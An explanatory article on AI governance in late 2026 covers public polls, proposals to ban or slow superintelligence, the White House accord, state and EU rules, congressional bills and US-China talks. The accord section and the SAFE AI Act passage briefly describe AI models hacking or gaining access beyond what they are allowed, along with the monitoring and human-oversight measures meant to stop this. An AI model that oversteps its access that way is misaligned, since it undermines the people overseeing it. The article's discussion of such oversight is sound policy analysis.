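The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would reject any. Waiting for proof also sounds more attractive when a question doesn't mention what people might lose by waiting.

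In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, the figure was also 64 per cent, but for the view that AI has been developing "too fast", which someone might hold because of jobs, electricity prices or extinction. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That question covers two subjects, and a voter can object to a nearby data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence.

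These polls suggest that most Americans want more caution, but none of them shows the strong buy-in that the statement requires. They also don't show how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk, and they cover only Americans.

### A ban or a slower pace

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the work. Governments would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside these places. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be ready to destroy the data centre.

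In the racing example, such a treaty would make the penalty for racing larger than any prize. It would also require an authority that could inspect and restrict computing worldwide, which people who share LeCun's fear of centralised control would see as a danger in itself. Giving an authority that much power is reasonable if disaster is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but much harder to justify at the risk levels most forecasters give.

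A national ban would be easier to pass. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new cabinet-level agency, according to Common Dreams. A new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all development of frontier AI, the most capable models. It modelled its campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, and its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The statistician Will Fithian favors an immediate stop to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international.

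Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then companies would coordinate their pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Employees of AI companies have written their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose title also suggests controlling the speed of the work instead of ending it.

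Only the second step would slow the race, but the first is the easiest, because a company can let evaluators in without falling far behind. The first step could also help with the others, since evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

Amodei would use the extra time for research on alignment and on reading models' internal states, and for more careful operations of the kind that made commercial flying safe. Hindustan Times reports that he comes close to admitting that the summer's hacking incidents were avoidable. This is an important reason for a slower pace, because carelessness is easier to fix than an unsolved scientific problem. But the extra time helps only if it goes into safety. A company that slowed all its research equally would reach the same dangerous system a little later, knowing no more about how to control it.

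### The case against slowing

Trump's objection that only China would gain would be strong if the United States slowed alone. In the example, a developer that waits while its rival races gets 18, the worst result in the table. This is a problem for a national ban, but much less so for a treaty that binds both countries. A country that is ahead can also wait for as long as its lead lasts, though it may not know how long that is.

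Critics also say that slowing down protects the leading firms. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told Hindustan Times that companies can slow down whenever they like, and that those asking for government help really want protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant firms in Silicon Valley should set safety standards for the whole world.

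Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but the example shows why it might be afraid to. An agreement would solve that problem, but an agreement among market leaders to compete less hard also looks like a cartel. Amodei says companies would need at least a waiver from competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

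Slowing may or may not protect the leading firms, depending on how it is done. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict those firms and let smaller ones catch up, while an expensive licence for every developer would favour the leaders. Gomez's question is a good reason for a public body to set the limits instead of the companies.

Supporters of rapid development also point to cures, cheap energy and an end to scarcity. The free-market Cato Institute makes a more moderate case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), which favours light regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

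The American government has also preferred to work with the companies instead of regulating them, as the vice president said in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

### What binds developers in December 2026

The companies' own safety policies bind them least, since a company can rewrite its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. We would expect this from the racing example, because a promise to wait is hardest to keep when competitors don't wait too. Voluntary restraint sometimes works, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI could have chosen to release it.

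On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promised:

- internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
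- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest.

The accord is voluntary, and the signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. They are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by then. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies face no stated penalty for missing them.

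The accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. That could matter if someone harmed by an AI system sued its developer. The executive order that Trump signed the same day has less substance. It directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and puts no duties on private companies.

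A June order set up a system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. It is also voluntary, but the government has used it to exert real power. OpenAI restricted the release of a model at the administration's request, AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). People could hardly consent to the government's testing framework, because they weren't allowed to read it. The White House had still not published it in September, a month after finalising it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

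In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It soon told developers that they must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But Congress is still considering whether federal law should require such reports.

Some US states already regulate frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, and Illinois has required safety audits. These laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, and don't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

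Trump also challenged the states' powers in December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original.

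The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to reduce serious risks and take a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. But the European rules mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market. They may not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory in America, for instance to help build the next one.

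| Measure | Who can enforce it | Main consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | The company | Loss of trust |
| White House accord | Nobody directly | Public criticism, perhaps a weaker defence in court |
| Federal testing before release | Nobody under the voluntary scheme itself | Conflict with the administration |
| State laws | State authorities | Fines |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Large fines, removal from the European market |

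### What Congress could add

Three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would turn some of these promises into duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

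The SAFE AI Act, still a draft for discussion, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which would close the gap in the European rules. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. If so, the SAFE AI Act would be the first of these bills to deal directly with both the race and the handoff of AI development to AI.

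Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

Trump could also veto any of these bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

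### The United States and China

American law can't solve the race with China, and the two governments have only begun to discuss it. On 24 September Trump said that both countries opposed guardrails on AI, and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Within two days the governments had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By 20 November Trump had announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, but he did not say what they would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

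The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

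Such statements are some evidence against the claim that China will race no matter what America does, but they are easy to make, and none of them limits how powerful a system either country may build. A warning channel could help contain an accident, and better testing could make both countries' systems safer. But if one government wanted to wait, neither measure would give it much confidence that the other was waiting too.

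The competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Such restrictions may lengthen America's lead, giving it more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to think that America wants to win the race rather than end it. The two leaders expect to meet again in December. If they agreed to let inspectors count the chips in each country's largest data centres, both countries would have a better reason to wait than another promise of human control would give them.
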